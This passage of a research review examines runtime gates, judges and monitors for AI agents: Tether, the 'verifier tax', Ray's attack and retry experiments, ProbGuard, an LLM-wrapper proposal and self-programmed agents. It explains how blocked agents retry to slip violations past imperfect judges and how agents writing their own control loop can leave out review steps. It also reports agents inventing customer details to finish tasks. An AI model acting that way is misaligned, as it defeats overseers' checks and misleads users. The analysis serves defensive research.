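| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 100% covers harmful runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or databases, although a stricter policy can stop many of those by forbidding such operations. They also left out attacks that depend on meaning, such as a harmful change to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by reading the content, which no formal monitor does.

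Two features of the experiment probably make the results look better than they would be in use. A language model refined the policy over several rounds, each of which included a test on benchmark runs. The experiment also used recordings, which can't react to a block as a live agent can.

Tether's false blocks come partly from caution. It treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having moved data between them, even if the files are unrelated. It also counts a search through all files as reading the secret ones, which accounts for 17 of the 74 blocked runs. In 50 others, the agent edited a protected file that the task hadn't asked it to touch, and Sistla and colleagues consider those blocks correct. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, blocking 4.7% of ordinary runs means stopping about 47 of them for each harmful run.

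Tracing also slowed the experiments noticeably, and someone has to write the policy. Sistla and colleagues compare writing it with the work on SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux, whose practical policies took about five years to develop.

### Two meanings of "verifier tax"

In the most pessimistic result about gates, which Dantas and colleagues report in their survey, a gate intercepted 94% of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly in most settings. They call this gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely the "verifier tax". The phrase comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for the extra calls and tokens that checking requires.

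Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks. In the simplest version, the model calls tools directly. In the most elaborate one, the same model serves as planner, actor, and reviewer, and the reviewer checks each action against the policy before it runs. They call the reviewer a verifier, but it is a judge in the sense used here. After three rejections in a row, the system carries out the last proposal anyway, so the reviewer can't always block an action. Only 28 runs reached this limit.

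The table compares these two versions. A success is unsafe if the agent reached the right final state but broke a rule on the way.

| Model and tasks | Safe successes, direct | Safe successes, with judge | Unsafe successes, direct | Unsafe successes, with judge | Tokens with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 2.6 times |
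| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.0 times |

The rate of safe success was close to zero without the judge, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with it. These figures don't support the claim, listed in one of the survey's tables, that enforcement reduces that rate. Enforcement did use more tokens, but the increase includes a planning call on every turn, so the review accounts for only part of it.

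Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rates to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, particularly inventing customers' details. Sah and colleagues also found many invented details, but in their printed example the agent made up a name and postcode in the version without a judge, where nothing had been blocked. The tool accepted them, and the task counted as a success. The agent would also have satisfied a rule that only required a successful identity check beforehand.

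The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where 93.7% of runs contained invented details and the judge barely changed the rate of unsafe successes. The judge probably missed most of them, as Sah and colleagues suggest when they write that text-only judges struggle to establish where a detail came from. They propose a deterministic check that every customer number in a call appeared in an earlier tool result. They have not tested it, but it follows the same principle as Tether's labels.

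Dantas and colleagues give the verifier tax their lowest rating for certainty because the only evidence for it is one study that nobody has repeated. The study is better evidence about the weakness of two small models and a text-reading judge than about gates in general.

### What an agent does after a block

Agents sometimes recover from a rejected call. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking without identifying the customer. The judge rejected the call, and the agent apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely. More often, agents failed to find a permitted alternative. But rejections alone explain little of the failure rate. Runs with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither and 7.7% for runs with both.

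Ray measured how gates affect live agents by running the same tasks with and without gates, with 949 runs in each condition. The agent was a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The reduction in attacks from the gate with the smaller judge is less impressive given how many calls it blocked. Blocking 78% of calls at random would reduce 45 attacks to about 10, if each attack needed one call and the agent never retried. The gate with the larger judge hardly affected the tasks, but its reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

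In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does later. This holds if the paired runs were otherwise identical, but an agent that samples its answers can also vary between runs by chance.

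There is reason to expect such an effect because a refusal message, like a critic's feedback, becomes part of the prompt and changes the probabilities of the model's next proposal. The model may ask the user for help, give up, or look for another way to the same result. Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals may be rare in a model's training text, so that the model makes more errors after a refusal and these errors build on one another. They present this as an untested hypothesis.

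**Tests without a gate cannot show how an agent responds to being blocked.** Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically as long as nothing blocks them, and whose actions get identical scores from the judge. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. If the judge misses 10% of violations, the agent that stops gets one through in 10% of runs. If the other agent tries up to ten times and the judge's errors are independent, it gets one through in 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of runs.

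A gate can account for the agent's reactions if they are known. Ray worked out the best possible gates for a small model of an agent that may retry once. With the risk limited to 5%, a gate that kept a record of all earlier proposals had an average penalty of 0.551 for blocking permitted actions, compared with 1.137 for a gate with a fixed threshold.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from recorded runs how likely an agent is to move from one situation to another, and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe drops too low. This suits rules like "don't leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on", which an agent can break just by letting time pass. A gate that waits until the ten minutes are up would act too late to prevent the violation.

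Giving household agents a new prompt when the monitor issued a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agents reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but they completed fewer tasks than with the new prompt. The monitor needed less than 50 milliseconds. But its forecasts are open to Ray's objection if the recorded runs contain no interventions.

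These results fit with the gains Reddy and colleagues found. Suppose an agent does 100 runs. In 30 runs that would have failed, a gate correctly blocks an action, and the agent then succeeds in 10 of them. The gate also wrongly blocks an action in 10 runs that would have succeeded, and 5 of those now fail. The net gain is 5 successes. If the gate wrongly blocks an action in 40 such runs and half of them fail, the result is a net loss of 10. A precise check on actions that ruin a task can thus raise the success rate, while a judge that blocks most calls will usually lower it.

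### A margin for adversaries

The previous section mentioned Ray's bound for a calibrated gate under attack. It depends on the *robustness margin* η, the largest increase in the miss rate that an adversary with limited means can cause. If calibration alone would keep the risk for a run of H steps at δ, the risk under attack is at most

δ + H × η

A company can make up for the margin by calibrating to a stricter miss rate at each step, δ/H − η instead of δ/H. This works only if η is smaller than δ/H.

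For a run of 100 steps and a total risk of 5%, δ/H is 0.05%. With a margin of 0.02 percentage points, the company has to calibrate to 0.03%, which requires at least 3,333 known violations instead of 1,999. With a margin of 0.05 percentage points or more, no calibration restores the guarantee.

The margin also has to be verified, which is harder because it is an upper limit on what any adversary with those means could achieve, and an experiment only shows what one attempt achieved. Ray measured increases of 20 points and more, which are far more than this correction could offset and don't establish an upper limit for any judge.

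A check that looks up a fare or a day's total has no such margin, because rewording doesn't change the number in the database. The same is true of a label that records where text came from. Ray therefore lists CaMeL as a design that addresses the margin through its architecture rather than by training a more robust judge. An adversary can still try to falsify the database or find an action that the rules don't cover, so the four conditions still apply.

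### Controllers that are themselves intelligent

Fixed checks cover only what somebody has written down. *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, proposes a controller without this limit. A large language model would learn only to continue text. A smaller AI, trained to have good aims, would handle all contact with the world and decide when and how to consult the large model.

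The post leaves open how to train the smaller AI that serves as the wrapper. Its author hopes this would be easier than training one large system for both intelligence and good aims, because the wrapper is small and communicates with the model in text. The wrapper wouldn't need complete knowledge of human values, since it could get that knowledge by prompting the model with the right questions.

One commenter objects that the hardest cases are actions whose effects are too complex or subtle for people to judge. The commenter argues that a simple wrapper wouldn't understand these effects either, and that one intelligent enough to understand them would be as hard to align as the model. The commenter still sees some value in the idea as a way to delay trouble. In reply, the author suggests that people may need to manage only one step beyond human ability, after which the AI could help with the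 next.

The objection is strong, and the four conditions make it more specific. With an intelligent wrapper, every action can still pass through one place. But the wrapper has no written rule to compare with its author's wishes, and nobody can prove anything about it as Sistla and colleagues did for their 24 rules. It would also learn about human values from the model it is supposed to control, which may not be trustworthy. Its decisions would have to be measured like those of any other judge, with misses, false blocks and a margin for adversaries. A fixed gate between the wrapper and the outside world could still enforce the rules that people can write.

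### Agents that write their own control program

In most harnesses, a loop written by a person determines what the model reads on each turn. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes this loop. The model instead writes a program on each turn, and the harness only runs it. The program can call tools, select what to keep from the current text, and call the model again with a new prompt, so the model controls how each turn leads to the next.

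This goes further than the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, where the model writes code that calls other models but a fixed loop still manages the main conversation. O'Connor proves that a model's output in such a system can set up any computable way of organising an agent, including an ordinary loop or an arrangement no engineer had planned.

Current models can work this way without special training. O'Connor designed a programming language called SPELL for this purpose and tested six strong models on two sets of coding tasks. Each model solved at least 12 of 32 tasks in one set, and all but one solved at least 12 of 31 in the other. GPT-5.4 used SPELL mainly to drop old material from its context window, and it used about a quarter as many tokens as it did in a conventional coding agent. It rarely divided work among several calls, although it could when the task required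 it.

When a model writes its own control program, safeguards that exist only in an engineer's loop no longer apply. That loop may have had a second model review every change, stopped after 50 turns, or kept each refusal in the context window. The model can leave all of this out without breaking a rule, just to save space. Checking the program before it runs is not a general solution, because by Rice's theorem no checker can predict the behaviour of every program.

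A controller can still restrict an agent's actions. In SPELL, a program can reach the outside world only through functions that the harness provides, and the user decides which groups of functions are available. For example, the user can let the program read files but not write them. The user can also put the agent inside a fixed program that runs tests or calls a reviewer when the agent finishes. These limits hold whatever program the model writes, as long as the model can't change the harness that runs it.

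Tracking information becomes harder, though. Suppose the model reads a secret file in one call and then starts a new call whose prompt doesn't contain it. A gate with a single label for the whole agent has to treat the new call as if it contained the secret, so it will block harmless messages. A less strict gate would have to follow every piece of text through the model's own program to determine which calls received the secret.
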